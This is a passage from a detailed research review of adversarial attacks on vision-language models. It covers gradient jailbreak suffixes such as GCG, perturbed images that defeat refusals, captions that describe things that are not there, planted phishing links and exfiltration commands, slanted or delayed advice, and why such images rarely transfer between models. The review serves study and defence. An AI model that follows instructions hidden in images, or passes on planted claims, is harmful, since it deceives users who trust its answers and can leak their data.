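The conjecture proved right almost immediately. In July 2023, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues) introduced GCG, the token-swapping method that Zhu and colleagues later tested on newer models. Carlini and Nasr, who had both worked on the conjecture, were co-authors. GCG uses the gradient to shortlist promising replacements for every token in a suffix, then tries a random selection of them in the model and keeps the one that lowers the loss most. An older method, AutoPrompt, first picks a single position and tries replacements only there, a small difference that mattered a great deal on the better-defended model.

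Zou and colleagues used GCG to optimise one 20-token suffix on 25 harmful requests, then tested it on 100 new ones. It worked on 98% of them with Vicuna-7B and 84% with Llama-2-7B-Chat, counting any reasonable attempt to comply as a success. They also ran a test closer to the earlier one, in which the model had to output an exact harmful string, averaging 16 tokens. GCG succeeded for 88% of strings on Vicuna and 57% on Llama-2. The earlier text attacks had reached at most 8% on Vicuna, with targets of one to three tokens. The set-ups differ (in the newer test, the attacker's tokens made up the whole user message), but a better attack probably explains at least part of so large a jump.

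The same experiments cast doubt on the text control in the panda study, which used AutoPrompt. With an agreeable opening as its target, AutoPrompt also succeeded on 98% of new requests on Vicuna-7B, and on 35% on Llama-2. Qi and colleagues had used the 66 insults as the target, and AutoPrompt had barely increased the number of harmful answers from a larger Vicuna-based model. The suffix length and the judging also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to the target alone. Still, a 2023 text attack with a well-chosen target could do far more than that control suggested. The images had succeeded even with the badly chosen target, which is evidence that they gave the attacker more room to optimise than text did.

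The best direct comparison with GCG comes from Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, later published at the machine learning conference ICML. They attacked a LLaVA model built on Llama-2-13B-Chat with images and, separately, with GCG, using the same training and test requests for both. For jailbreaks, one of several kinds of attack they tested, they optimised both the images and the GCG text to make the model begin its answer agreeably, then checked the answers to 100 new requests by hand. Images succeeded more than 80% of the time on every kind of attack, and text did worse.

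The comparison may have favoured images, though. Bailey and colleagues allowed GCG 32 tokens, which they gave as the length of an image in LLaVA. But an image takes up 576 positions in LLaVA-1.5. If the version they attacked worked in the same way, the image had many times more positions than the text.

The difference in computing time is also less clear than the factor of 12 suggests. *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GCG needed about 12 hours on two A100 graphics processors to complete 500 steps. Bailey and colleagues allowed up to 12 hours on one A100 to optimise images that forced the model to output a fixed sentence whatever the user asked. The tasks differ, but optimising an image to work with any request is not always quick either.

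Text attacks have kept improving. In *Claudini* (2026), AI coding agents repeatedly rewrote attack algorithms and produced versions that beat more than 30 published methods, though the tests were on a safety filter and on prompt injection rather than on a chat model's refusals. Images can still defeat refusals, but the contrast with text is no longer as stark as in mid-2023, when images worked every time and text hardly ever did. A developer who perfectly protected a VLM's image input would still face text attacks that work on many of the same requests.

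### Later image attacks and the models they used

Later work on images has mostly refined the recipe. Mia and Amini (2025), in *JaiLIP*, a paper presented at a machine learning conference that year, replaced the fixed limit on pixel changes with a penalty. The attack lowers the sum

average squared pixel change + c × loss on the target text,

where c sets how much the attacker cares about the text compared with the look of the picture. A pixel may change a lot if that helps the attack enough to pay for itself.

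Mia and Amini optimised images on 66 derogatory sentences and tested them with RealToxicityPrompts. On BLIP-2, another early VLM, the share of outputs with a toxic attribute rose from 33.7% with a clean image to 69.2%, compared with 64.0% for their best PGD image. On MiniGPT-4, the share rose from 28.0% to 66.4%, compared with 57.1% for PGD.

The size of this improvement is doubtful. Qi and colleagues had already reported 67.2% on MiniGPT-4 with ordinary PGD at 64/255, slightly more than the new method achieved. Their figure for a clean image was also higher, so the two tests were not identical. But the newer paper's lead on MiniGPT-4 depends on a PGD baseline about 10 points below the best reported PGD result.

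The paper also calls its images imperceptible, but its own measurements don't support this. On structural similarity, where identical pictures score 1, the JaiLIP image for BLIP-2 scored 0.474, compared with 0.598 for the PGD image at 16/255 and 0.313 for the one at 32/255. On a second measure, of how different two pictures look to a person, the JaiLIP image was close to the 32/255 one. JaiLIP therefore gets about five more toxic outputs per hundred from BLIP-2 than PGD at 32/255 does, with a similar amount of visible noise.

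Mia and Amini also optimised images on 130 answers about transport and put 150 transport questions to the attacked models, with GPT-5 as the judge. The share of harmful answers rose from 30.0% to 75.3% on BLIP-2 and from 46.7% to 84.7% on MiniGPT-4. The example they print is a request for a way to roll through stop signs without being caught. With a clean image, BLIP-2 repeated the request instead of refusing it. With the altered image, it wrote a numbered list of steps, one of which was to slow down and come to a complete stop. At least in this example, the attack turned a model that failed to answer into one that answered badly, which a study of refusals should distinguish from overcoming a refusal.

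Running attacks is expensive, and a new attack can always overturn a good result. Li, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Retention Score*, therefore tried to measure robustness without attacking at all. They generate variations on a picture, collect the VLM's answers to a set of prompts, and have a judge model estimate the probability that each answer is toxic. The score is

√(π/2) × average of (probability not toxic − probability toxic),

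with negative differences counted as zero. It ranked MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and LLaVA consistently with the success rates of the panda attack and took up to 30 times less computation. By this score, most VLMs were less robust than the plain language models they were built on, which supports the suspicion that adding vision weakens safety.

Li and colleagues also prove a guarantee: under their assumptions, a change to the picture smaller than the score cannot make the answer toxic. The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. The guarantee is far too small to stop the attacks above. The difference between the two probabilities is at most 1, so the score is at most √(π/2), or about 1.25. In a picture of 224 × 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1, changing every value by 16/255 is a change of size

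16/255 × √150,528 ≈ 24.3,

which is about 19 times the largest score any model could get. The score may be a good way to rank models, but a perfect score would not rule out the weakest attack in the panda study.

All these numbers should be treated with caution, mainly because MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP, BLIP-2 and the early LLaVAs are small research models from 2023. Rando and colleagues' work on Chameleon suggests that gradient attacks also work on other designs, but success rates on one generation of models don't predict success rates on the next. Public accounts of this research haven't always made that clear. In June 2026, Florida International University (2026), where Mia and Amini work, announced that an altered picture of a panda could act as a "skeleton key" to a business's AI agent, and that JaiLIP images had nearly doubled the number of harmful responses. The announcement named BLIP-2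 as the model tested. A business that runs an agent on a 2026 model would need to test that model to know whether the attack works on it.

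## Experiments with full access: fluent answers with altered meaning

In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, but when someone else has altered the image, the user is usually the victim. They ask an ordinary question about a picture from a website or an email, and the attack works only if they believe the reply. The attacker therefore wants a fluent, plausible answer, which need not contain anything a model should refuse to write. Kadvil, Fares and Tal (2026), in *VALD*, call these misleading attacks to distinguish them from jailbreaks. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, point out that such attacks exploit the trust people place in a well-behaved model. Training the model to refuse more requests does not help, because the user's request is harmless.

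There are exceptions. The same researchers used altered images to get forbidden pictures past a platform's filters, and there the user can be the attacker. In *VIP* (2025), the alteration protects privacy by hiding one region of a photograph from the model while the rest of the caption stays similar.

These attacks differ in how much of the image's true content remains in the answer. Some make the model describe a completely different scene, others add a false claim to a true description, and the subtlest keep the facts but change the opinion or advice.

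### Describing things that are not there

Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, attacked OpenFlamingo, an open VLM with nine billion parameters. They used the same loss as the jailbreak studies, with a caption as the target text. They limited the change to 1/255 or 4/255, far less than the 16/255 of the panda study, because an honest user might notice visible noise. They counted an attack as successful only if the output contained the whole target caption.

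After 500 steps of a PGD variant, the target "Please reset your password" appeared in 51.7% of outputs with a perturbation limit of 1/255 and in all of them at 4/255. A longer target, about a person suffering severe side effects after vaccination, appeared in 4.0% and 83.8% of outputs at the same limits. In a separate test on 100 images at 1/255, the success rate rose from 56% after 500 steps to 83% after 5,000. These figures measure how often the attack controlled the output, not how often the output would deceive a reader. A password reset request is a strange caption for a photograph of horses, but a false claim about vaccination could pass unnoticed under a picture of a clinic.

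The researchers also ran untargeted attacks, which only made the true caption unlikely. They scored the results with CIDEr, which measures how many word sequences a caption shares with human captions of the same picture and gives rare sequences more weight. The average score fell from 84.0 to 9.6 at a budget of 1/255 and to 1.7 at 4/255. Human captions shuffled at random among the pictures score about 3.0, so at the larger budget the model's captions fitted their pictures no better than captions of other pictures.

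Many of the captions at 1/255 were still fluent. For a herd of grazing horses, the model wrote "A giraffe in an enclosure is attempting to drink from a bucket." At 4/255, some captions became incoherent, and one only repeated "spider web". An attack that only pushes the model away from the correct caption doesn't require the new caption to make sense. A targeted attack avoids this problem because the attacker writes the sentence that the model is pushed to produce.

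An attacker can also reuse one alteration on many pictures. In *CaptionFool*, Parekh (2026) changed 7 of the 577 patches that a captioning model reads, about 1.2% of the image. The model then produced the attacker's chosen caption 94–96% of the time, whatever the picture showed. The captions included slang chosen to get past moderation filters.

An attacker can replace a scene with access to only the vision encoder, without the language model's weights. The attack in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) works this way, so it takes less computation and may affect every system that uses the same public encoder. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) describes one such method within a budget of 4/255. The attacker chooses a second picture and alters the first until each of its patch vectors resembles the vector at the same position in the second. The language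 model then receives something close to the encoding of a real photograph and describes it as fluently as it would any other.

If the encoder is the weak point, a more robust encoder should help. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which an untargeted attack at 8/255 made a model with a standard CLIP encoder describe a baseball batter as a man in a wheelchair holding luggage. With encoders that the researchers had trained to resist such attacks, the model still described a baseball player.

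Zhang and colleagues illustrate the limit of changing what a model sees by imagining an attacker who can make it see any picture in place of the real one. Even this attacker cannot make a model with access to the news answer "who died today?" with the name of a living celebrity, since no picture makes that an honest answer. An attacker who also controls the question can get round this limit. In one demonstration, the visible picture was a headline about a dead billionaire, but the perturbation made the model see a photograph of Elon Musk. When asked who it was, the model named Musk, and anyone reading the exchange would conclude that Musk had died. The group's images also worked on commercial models.

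### True descriptions with a false addition

Partial replacement can be more convincing than complete replacement. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* reports that the attacked model often describes one scene containing elements of both pictures, even in attacks that counted as successful. The paper calls this semantic fusion.

*Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector* (2025) gives an example in which the false detail fits the scene. The target caption was a dog lying on a bed with a pillow. GPT-4 correctly described a mosaic-tiled bench with a red cushion and embedded lights, but added a small dog curled up on the cushion. In other examples, the attack changed the answer about one attribute of an object while answers to unrelated questions stayed accurate, so a suspicious user who asked an unrelated question would find nothing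 wrong.

To make a model output a false claim about the world, an attacker has to influence the text it generates as well as the objects it recognizes. Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, tried to hide instructions in images and audio clips. Adding the instruction to the image as text, or to the clip as a voice command, did not work on the models they tested. Giving an image the same vectors as a written instruction also failed, because encoders and word embeddings produce very different vectors. Even a successful match would have erased the image's content.

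They instead minimized the loss on a target text. One attack made the model's first answer a phishing message. Another made the model say that it would always follow some instruction, such as talking like a pirate. This statement stayed in the conversation as part of the model's input for each later answer, and the model tended to obey it. LLaVA discussed a picture correctly but added mentions of a cow, and PandaGPT, which also accepts sound, mentioned Italy when asked about an audio clip.

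The researchers set no limit on the perturbation and reported no success rates, so their examples show only that the attack is possible. The attack was also easy to spot, since the user could read the instruction in the first answer.

Bailey and colleagues removed the visible instruction by using prompt matching. This is one of their methods for making image hijacks, their name for images that control a VLM's behaviour. They wanted an image to have the same effect as a text prompt claiming that the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome. They recorded the probabilities that LLaVA gave to each token with this prompt, across 82,000 requests, many of them repeats, and then optimised the image so that LLaVA gave similar probabilities without the prompt. Matching only the final text would have provided little signal for optimising the image, because the prompt rarely changes the answer to a question such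 as what the capital of the United States is. The prompt can still shift the probabilities slightly, and the method uses those shifts.

They tested the images on 20 questions and judged the answers by hand. With no limit on how much the pixels could change, 85% of the answers were consistent with the tower being in Rome, compared with 100% for the text prompt and none for an unaltered image. Some answers went beyond the wording of the prompt. For example, when asked which river runs beside the tower, the model named the Tiber. Success fell to 40% when pixel changes were limited to 32/255, and to 5% (one question) at 8/255.

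Forcing LLaVA to output a fixed sentence was much easier. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, an image made it output a link to a malicious website in 94% of attempts, while the Eiffel Tower attack on the same model never worked at that budget. A patch covering 7% of the picture succeeded 95% of the time. Another image made the model write a command to email the user's message to the attacker, in 73% of attempts at 8/255 and 96% at 32/255. An assistant that executes such commands could leak the message before the user reads the answer.

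*Attention Hijacking* (2026) aims for one altered image that produces the same response to many different questions. That makes the attack reliable, but a user who gets the same reply to two unrelated questions will probably become suspicious.

### True descriptions with the attacker's slant

In *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) aimed for answers that responded to the user's question and described the real picture, but also had a property the attacker chose. They called the hidden cause of that property a meta-instruction. For example, an adversarial image of a share-price chart could lead the model to discuss the chart optimistically or pessimistically.

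Their method depends on the choice of target texts. For each of 15 images, ChatGPT wrote 100 questions about the picture and answered them with the desired slant. The researchers used 40% of these pairs to optimise the image, limiting the perturbation to 32/255, and the rest to test it. Qi and colleagues had used insults unrelated to the picture as targets, but these targets were relevant answers, so an image that made them likely had to preserve enough of the scene for the model to discuss it.

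The study covered twelve properties: three kinds of sentiment, two levels of formality, three languages, two political slants, a spam message and a malicious link. It used classifiers to assess sentiment, formality and language, ChatGPT to assess politics and spam, and a text search to find the links. The table covers five of the twelve properties and gives the percentage of answers that had each one. Each cell shows the percentage without an attack, then with the altered image, and then, in brackets, with an ordinary text instruction asking for the same property.

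| Property | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive tone | 18 → 44 (61) | 13 → 41 (68) | 11 → 43 (36) |
| Negative tone | 16 → 33 (16) | 3 → 5 (25) | 26 → 18 (2) |
| Spanish | 0 → 80 (79) | 0 → 21 (1) | 0 → 37 (1) |
| Republican slant | 0 → 45 (22) | 0 → 18 (27) | 0 → 27 (13) |
| Spam | 0 → 51 (36) | 0 → 33 (9) | 0 → 49 (1) |

Zhang and colleagues describe all twelve results as comparable to text instructions, which overstates some of them. The image for a negative tone barely affected LLaVA and made InstructBLIP less negative. Three of the properties (English, formal language and a neutral tone) were already common without an attack, so those results are weak evidence of the attack's effect. Some of the images' advantage over text instructions also came from how badly these models followed instructions. LLaVA, for example, answered in Spanish only 1% of the time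 when asked to. The researchers suspect that the images recovered abilities of the underlying language model that later training had suppressed. Still, politically slanted answers from MiniGPT-4 rose from 0% to 45%, which is a large effect for an attack that leaves the answer on topic.

Lan, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Phi*, trained images on pairs of answers to the same question, one with the attacker's opinion and one with the opposite opinion. They adapted the objective from preference training, which developers use to make a model favour some answers over others. Leaving out a final transformation, the attack raises

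log [p(slanted | altered) / p(slanted | original)] − β · log [p(opposite | altered) / p(opposite | original)],

where "altered" and "original" are the two versions of the image and β sets the weight of the second term. Suppose an alteration makes the slanted answer four times as likely and the opposite answer half as likely. With β = 1, the result is 1.39 + 0.69 = 2.08. An alteration that made both answers four times as likely would score zero. The attack therefore gains nothing from making the topic or the shared vocabulary more likely.

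The group tested LLaVA-1.5, Llama-3.2 and Qwen2.5-VL. In one example, the unaltered model praised the balance of toppings and crust on a pizza slice, while the attacked model called the slice unsatisfactory. In another, the model declined to say whether owning gold bars appealed to it before the attack, but endorsed buying precious metals afterward. Lan and colleagues note that such answers contain nothing a filter for harmful content would flag. A slanted answer about a travel photograph could hurt the destination as well as the user.

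The attacker can also delay the effect. Schlarmann and Hein (2026), in *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations*, used the fact that a picture normally stays in the model's context for the whole conversation. Their attack maximises the sum

log p(normal answer | first question) + log p(planted advice | conversation so far, trigger question).

The first term keeps the initial caption accurate. The second makes the model give the attacker's advice when the user raises a certain topic, such as which shares to buy. The researchers varied the length of the conversation during optimisation, up to eight turns, so that the attack would not depend on one particular conversation history.

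The attacks, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, targeted Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, using 20 everyday photographs and 20 pictures of landmarks. The planted advice included recommendations for a political party, GameStop shares, a phone and a nonexistent "Apple iCar". An attack counted as successful only if the advice appeared after the trigger question and in none of the earlier answers. The attacks still worked in conversations of more than 25 turns and with reworded questions. These models are much newer than MiniGPT-4, so gradient attacks on VLMs are not limited to the 2023 generation. The results do not show whether the same models' refusals are as easy to defeat.

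### Checking that an answer fits the picture

Zhang and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to show that the answers still matched the images. They first compared the encoder's vectors for the original and altered images. On MiniGPT-4, the average similarity was 0.580 for altered images, 0.685 for ordinary edits such as blurring or flipping, and 0.535 for unrelated images. The altered images therefore scored closer to unrelated images than to ordinary edits. The same was true on InstructBLIP but not on LLaVA.

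They also measured structural similarity, which compares images at the level of pixels. The altered images scored almost as well as the ordinary edits (0.351 against 0.378 on MiniGPT-4). But the ordinary edits included flips and changes of perspective, which lower the score by moving pixels without altering what the picture shows, so their score is easy to match.

A third check tested whether the attacked model agreed that a label, such as the name of the main object, described the picture. MiniGPT-4 agreed 67% of the time, about the same as the 69% for clean images, but its answers are weak evidence because it rejected the correct label for nearly a third of the clean images.

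The last check gave the most impressive result. ChatGPT judged about 96% of the answers relevant to both the label and the question, compared with none of those produced by Qi and colleagues' jailbreak method. This is good evidence that the slanted answers stayed on topic, but it does not establish that they were true. For example, an answer that calls a falling share price a promising rise is still relevant to a price chart and a question about buying. The researchers did not test whether people found the answers plausible, and listed this as future work.

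*VisInject* (2026) separately measures whether the image disrupted the answer and whether the attacker's content got into it, which a single success rate can confuse. For disruption, it compares the characters of the answers before and after the attack, and counts the answer as affected if their similarity is below 0.85. "The mug is safe for the microwave" and "The mug is not safe for the microwave" have a similarity of 0.94, so the reversal would not count. A paraphrase with the same meaning could easily fall below the threshold and be counted as affected.

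The keyword test in the 2026 study by Schlarmann and Hein suits their purpose, but it would also count as a success an answer that named the phone to advise against it. *VIP* reports the similarity between captions before and after the attack only for images where the hiding worked, so the scores leave out the failures.

An invented example shows why an answer's wording is not enough to tell whether its meaning has been altered. A seller's photograph shows a red kettle with a cracked lid. Three accurate captions mention the crack, while a caption steered by the seller leaves it out and offers praise instead. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so a lower number means more fluent text. The perplexities are made up, and the last column counts how many of a caption's words also appear in the first caption.

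| Caption | Perplexity | Words shared with the first |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: "A red electric kettle with a cracked lid stands on a white counter." | 18 | 13 of 13 |
| Honest: "The photo shows a red kettle on a kitchen counter; its lid is cracked." | 15 | 8 of 14 |
| Honest: "Red kettle, lid cracked, photographed on a white worktop." | 37 | 7 of 9 |
| Steered: "A red electric kettle with a sturdy lid stands on a white counter." | 16 | 12 of 13 |

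A perplexity limit strict enough to reject the steered caption would also reject two of the accurate ones. Word overlap does even worse, since the steered caption is closer to the first accurate caption than either of the others is. A judge that checks whether the text is relevant to a kettle would accept all four. The attacked model still chooses likely tokens, and "sturdy" is at least as ordinary a word for a lid as "cracked". Detecting the false description requires comparing the caption with the lid in the photograph.

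A false caption can be more fluent than one that gets the scene right. In the baseball example from *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, the false caption about the man in the wheelchair was fluent. With one of the hardened encoders, the caption kept the right scene but described the player as "getting ready to the pants is getting ready to hit the ball".

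## Transfer experiments: does an optimised image work on another model?

Most of the attacks described so far used the weights of the target model, or at least of its vision encoder. Companies that sell access to large VLMs usually keep these weights private, so an attacker has to optimise the image on an open model, called the surrogate, and hope that it transfers to the target.

Images optimised to defeat refusals have mostly failed to transfer to other models, while images that cause a model to misidentify what they show have transferred much better. In 2023 there were good reasons to expect optimised images to transfer. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that adversarial examples often transfer between classifiers. Text jailbreaks seemed to transfer too, as GCG suffixes computed on open models worked on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard, although *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*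 (2024) disputes how general that result is.

### A first test with three models

Qi and colleagues tested their images on models other than the one they had attacked. They again used the text openings from RealToxicityPrompts, and the table gives the percentage of outputs with at least one toxic attribute.

| Image optimised on | Tested on MiniGPT-4 | Tested on InstructBLIP | Tested on LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
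| No attack | 34.8 | 34.2 | 9.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 67.2 | 57.5 | 17.9 |
| InstructBLIP | 52.4 | 61.3 | 20.6 |
| LLaVA | 44.8 | 46.5 | 52.3 |

Toxicity rose in every case, so some of the effect transferred. It transferred best from MiniGPT-4 to InstructBLIP, where the transferred image added 23.3 points, 86% of what an image optimised on InstructBLIP added. These two models have a lot in common, including a frozen Vicuna and the same kind of vision encoder. On LLaVA, whose language model had been trained with RLHF, the transferred images added 8.7 and 11.4 points, compared with 43.1 for an image optimised on LLaVA.

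This is a weak test of whether jailbreaks transfer, because a slight change of tone is enough to raise a toxicity score. The researchers also made four images per model and reported only the strongest result for each pair, so a typical image would have done worse. They compared the results with those for an ordinary photograph rather than an equally noisy image with no harmful target, so it is hard to know how much of the smaller increases came from the noise alone.

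### More than 40 models

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger and stricter test in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, using more than 40 open VLMs. Most came from Prismatic, a collection of models that combine different vision encoders and language models but were trained with the same code. They built 18 of the models themselves, some around newer language models such as Llama 3. With so many combinations, they could check whether an image transferred better between models that shared a particular component.

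The researchers used helpful answers to harmful requests as target texts, instead of insults. They used Claude 3 Opus to judge whether each model's answers were both harmful and useful to someone with a harmful aim. They compared the optimised image's score with that of the starting image, so a model that already complied with the starting image did not count as a case of transfer.

The researchers first optimised images on each of 30 models separately. Every image jailbroke the model it was optimised on in fewer than 500 steps, whether or not the language model had received safety training. None jailbroke any other model, even when the two models had the same vision encoder or the same language model, or when the researchers changed the starting image or the set of target texts.

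Optimising on several models at once is a common way to make attacks transfer, because the result can't depend on the quirks of just one. The researchers made three groups of eight VLMs and optimised a single image for each group. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group, including on requests it had not been optimised for, but failed on every model outside the group. Optimising an image against eight models took about as many steps as optimising it against one.

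Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that an image gives the optimiser too much freedom, because it can take vastly more values than a GCG suffix. If a huge number of images can jailbreak any given model, the optimiser will stop at one of the first it reaches, and that image may exploit details no other model shares. Optimising against eight models instead of one would rule out some of these images but still leave far too many. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why attacking eight models was no harder than attacking one, and it suggests that an attacker should restrict the image instead of adding more models.

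The study searched hard for transferable image jailbreaks and mostly failed to find them. It used a straightforward attack, however, and notes that such jailbreaks may still exist.

### Models that are nearly the same

The researchers then tested transfer where it should be easiest, between four VLMs that started from the same encoder, language model and randomly initialised projector. One was trained on a standard set of image conversations, and the other three on that set plus more data. An image optimised on the first model raised the harmfulness score of the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the first model.

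An image optimised on a VLM after one pass through its training data also worked less and less well as that model was trained further. After three passes, the model's score under attack was about 40%, not far above its score of about 30% without an attack.

An image optimised on a VLM trained in a single stage did not transfer at all to a VLM that differed only in having LLaVA's extra first stage, which some newer recipes skip. Only the projector learns in that stage, so its main effect is to give the projector a different starting point for the second. This suggests that the projector is an important reason why transfer fails.

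The last experiment used nine closely related models. The researchers picked one as the target, optimised an image on the other eight, and repeated this with different targets. These images pushed the harmfulness score close to its maximum on every target except the two-stage model, where they had no effect. Images optimised on only one or two related models transferred less well than those optimised on eight. So adding models to the group does help if they are closely related to the target.

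Models this closely related also exist outside the laboratory. A company that trains a public VLM a little further on its own data produces a close relative of the original. Its product may be more vulnerable to optimised images than a model built separately, although an attacker would rarely have eight other relatives of it to work with.

### A disputed claim of transfer

These results contradict Niu, Ren and colleagues (2024), who reported in *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model* that images optimised on three versions of MiniGPT-4 also jailbroke other open VLMs, including LLaVA. Schaeffer and colleagues searched that paper for an explanation.

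Schaeffer and colleagues found several problems with how the earlier paper measured success. It counted any answer that did not begin with a listed refusal phrase as a jailbreak, so nonsense could count. It also did not report a baseline rate without the attack. Its rate for LLaVA was about 25%, close to what Schaeffer and colleagues saw from their own models without an attack. Many of the differences it reported were around 5 points, while Schaeffer and colleagues' own scores varied by about 10 from sampling alone.

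They also repeated the paper's main example of a transferred jailbreak, a request for a fake news story about a politician. LLaVA wrote an almost identical story when they sent the same request with no image. Some of the images may still have transferred, but an experiment needs a no-image control to show that.

### A proof about two equivalent networks

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue that optimised images transfer between classifiers but not between VLMs because the attacks act in different places. A change to the input can transfer because different models respond to inputs in similar ways, but a change to a model's internal representation (the numbers it computes while processing the input) usually can't, because each model arranges those numbers differently.

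A small example shows the idea. Suppose a network refuses a request whenever a certain score is positive. It represents the request internally as (1, −1) and computes the score with the weights (2, 1), so the score is

2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1,

and it refuses. A second network holds the same information rotated by a quarter turn. Its representation is (−1, −1) and its weights are (1, −2), so its score is −1 + 2 = 1 and it refuses as well. If it applies the same rotation to every request, the two networks always give the same answer, and nobody could tell them apart from the outside.

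Now suppose that an attacker can reach inside the first network and add (−0.8, −0.4) to its representation. This changes the score by

2 × (−0.8) + 1 × (−0.4) = −2,

so the score falls to −1 and the network complies. Adding the same numbers to the second network's representation changes its score by

1 × (−0.8) + (−2) × (−0.4) = 0,

and it still refuses. If the attacker had changed the wording of the request instead, both scores would have moved by the same amount.

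The general proof has the same structure. The first network computes f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its representation of the input x and w is its list of weights. The second uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. The matrices cancel:

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x).

The two networks therefore compute the same function, so any change to x changes both outputs by the same amount. An internal change δ alters the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ). These are equal for every δ only if wᵀQ = wᵀ, meaning that Q leaves the direction the attacker needs unchanged, which an arbitrary matrix will almost never do.

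How much of the effect survives on average? Gupta and colleagues take Q to be a random rotation or reflection and assume that the attacker has chosen the most damaging δ of a given size, which points along w. The fraction of the effect that reaches the second network is then the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. Its average is zero, because half the time the change pushes the second network in the wrong direction. Ignoring the sign, its average size in a representation of H numbers is about

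√(2/(πH)).

Many language models with seven or eight billion parameters use vectors of 4,096 numbers, which gives √(2/(4,096π)) ≈ 0.0125. On average, about 1.2% of the effect would transfer.

The paper describes this average as falling exponentially with H, but by its own formula it falls only as 1/√H, so representations four times as large cut it in half. What does fall exponentially is the chance of strong transfer. The probability that at least a fraction t of the effect gets through is at most

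2 exp(−(H − 1)t²/2).

For t = 0.1, this bound is about 1.2% when H is 1,024 and about three in a billion when H is 4,096. The average effect falls only from 2.5% to 1.2% over the same range.

The proof shows that two models can behave identically and still respond differently to the same internal change, but it can't be used to predict how often images transfer between real VLMs. Real networks are not random rotations of each other, as the paper acknowledges. They also don't compute exactly the same function, and they have many layers after the point of attack instead of a single list of weights.

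The experiments give the idea better support. Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. Changes to pixels transferred between them about as well as expected, while changes to the networks' internal layers mostly did not, apart from some transfer at the first layer. On text-only models, they optimised 80 vectors that went before a request and did not have to match any words. These rarely worked on other models of the same width, but they often worked on 13 versions of one Llama model that had been trained further on different data. The average cosine similarity between the representations was above 0.9 for pairs of these versions and below 0.05 for pairs of unrelated models.

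### Is an image an internal change?

The proof does not by itself explain the failures with VLMs, so Gupta and colleagues add a further step. They treat text as a VLM's real input and an image as closer to an internal change, because the image reaches the language model as vectors that need not correspond to any words. They compare the image to an implant in a human brain.

This is a reasonable way to describe what happens inside the language model, but the attacker can't insert vectors there. The attacker sends pixels, which each VLM turns into vectors with its own encoder and projector. In the proof, both networks receive the same internal change, whereas two VLMs given the same image will normally produce different vectors, even if their language models are identical. If two VLMs did compute the same function of their images and text, the proof would imply that a jailbreak image must transfer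 perfectly, since pixels are an input like any other.

Measurements in the same paper suggest a simpler explanation. When the researchers fed ordinary images to pairs of VLMs and compared the vectors after the projector, no pair produced similar vectors. They also optimised vectors directly at that point, bypassing the encoder and projector, and these attacks did transfer to other VLMs. So it seems that language models can react to the same harmful vectors in the same way, but that an image which produces those vectors in one VLM produces different ones in another. This fits the experiment in which changing the projector's training schedule was enough to block transfer. However, an attacker who can submit only images can't use the optimised vectors unless some image produces them in the target.

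Rando and colleagues found that images optimised on Chameleon did not transfer across models. Chameleon has no projector, and a picture reaches its main network as tokens, in much the same form as text. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that images fail to transfer because they are outside the vocabulary, since Chameleon images would then be expected to transfer as text does. A single image could still be universal on the model it was made for, and one optimised on ten requests worked on 72.5% of new ones.

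Gupta and colleagues respond that the Chameleon models probably represent images too differently from one another for optimised images to transfer. That may well be true, but they did not study models of this type. And if images transfer only when representations are similar enough, someone has to measure that similarity before the explanation can be used to predict anything.

An optimised image can fail even on the same language model if the path from pixels to that model changes. Rando and colleagues tried two versions of their smooth replacement for Chameleon's rounding step. The first passed vectors straight to the language model. Images optimised this way jailbroke Chameleon on 70.0% of requests while the replacement was in place, but on none once the normal rounding step was restored. The second stayed closer to the model's real vocabulary by producing weighted mixtures of actual tokens,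 and restoring the rounding step reduced its success rate only from 71.3% to 47.5%.

### An image that transferred between open models

Gupta and colleagues noted that text jailbreaks did transfer between VLMs. They optimised GCG suffixes on two Prismatic models at a time and tested them, without an image, on 14 others. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100%, and transfer was better between models that shared a language model. The obvious next step for an attacker is to make an image behave more like text.

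In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) present UltraBreak, an attack designed to work across models. They think earlier images failed to transfer because they overfitted to details of the surrogate that other models did not share. UltraBreak therefore requires the image to keep working when it is moved, turned or resized, and discourages patterns that depend on individual pixels. It also changes the loss to reward answers close in meaning to the target instead of one exact wording.

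The researchers optimised one image on Qwen2-VL and tested it on other open VLMs. They sent it with extra wording that encouraged the model to comply, so the whole effect can't be attributed to the image. They also tested the wording without the image. The table gives the percentage of requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, that a judge model counted as successful.

| Model | No attack | Extra wording only | Extra wording and image |
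|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL (surrogate) | 0.4 | 10.2 | 72.7 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9 | 10.4 | 71.9 |
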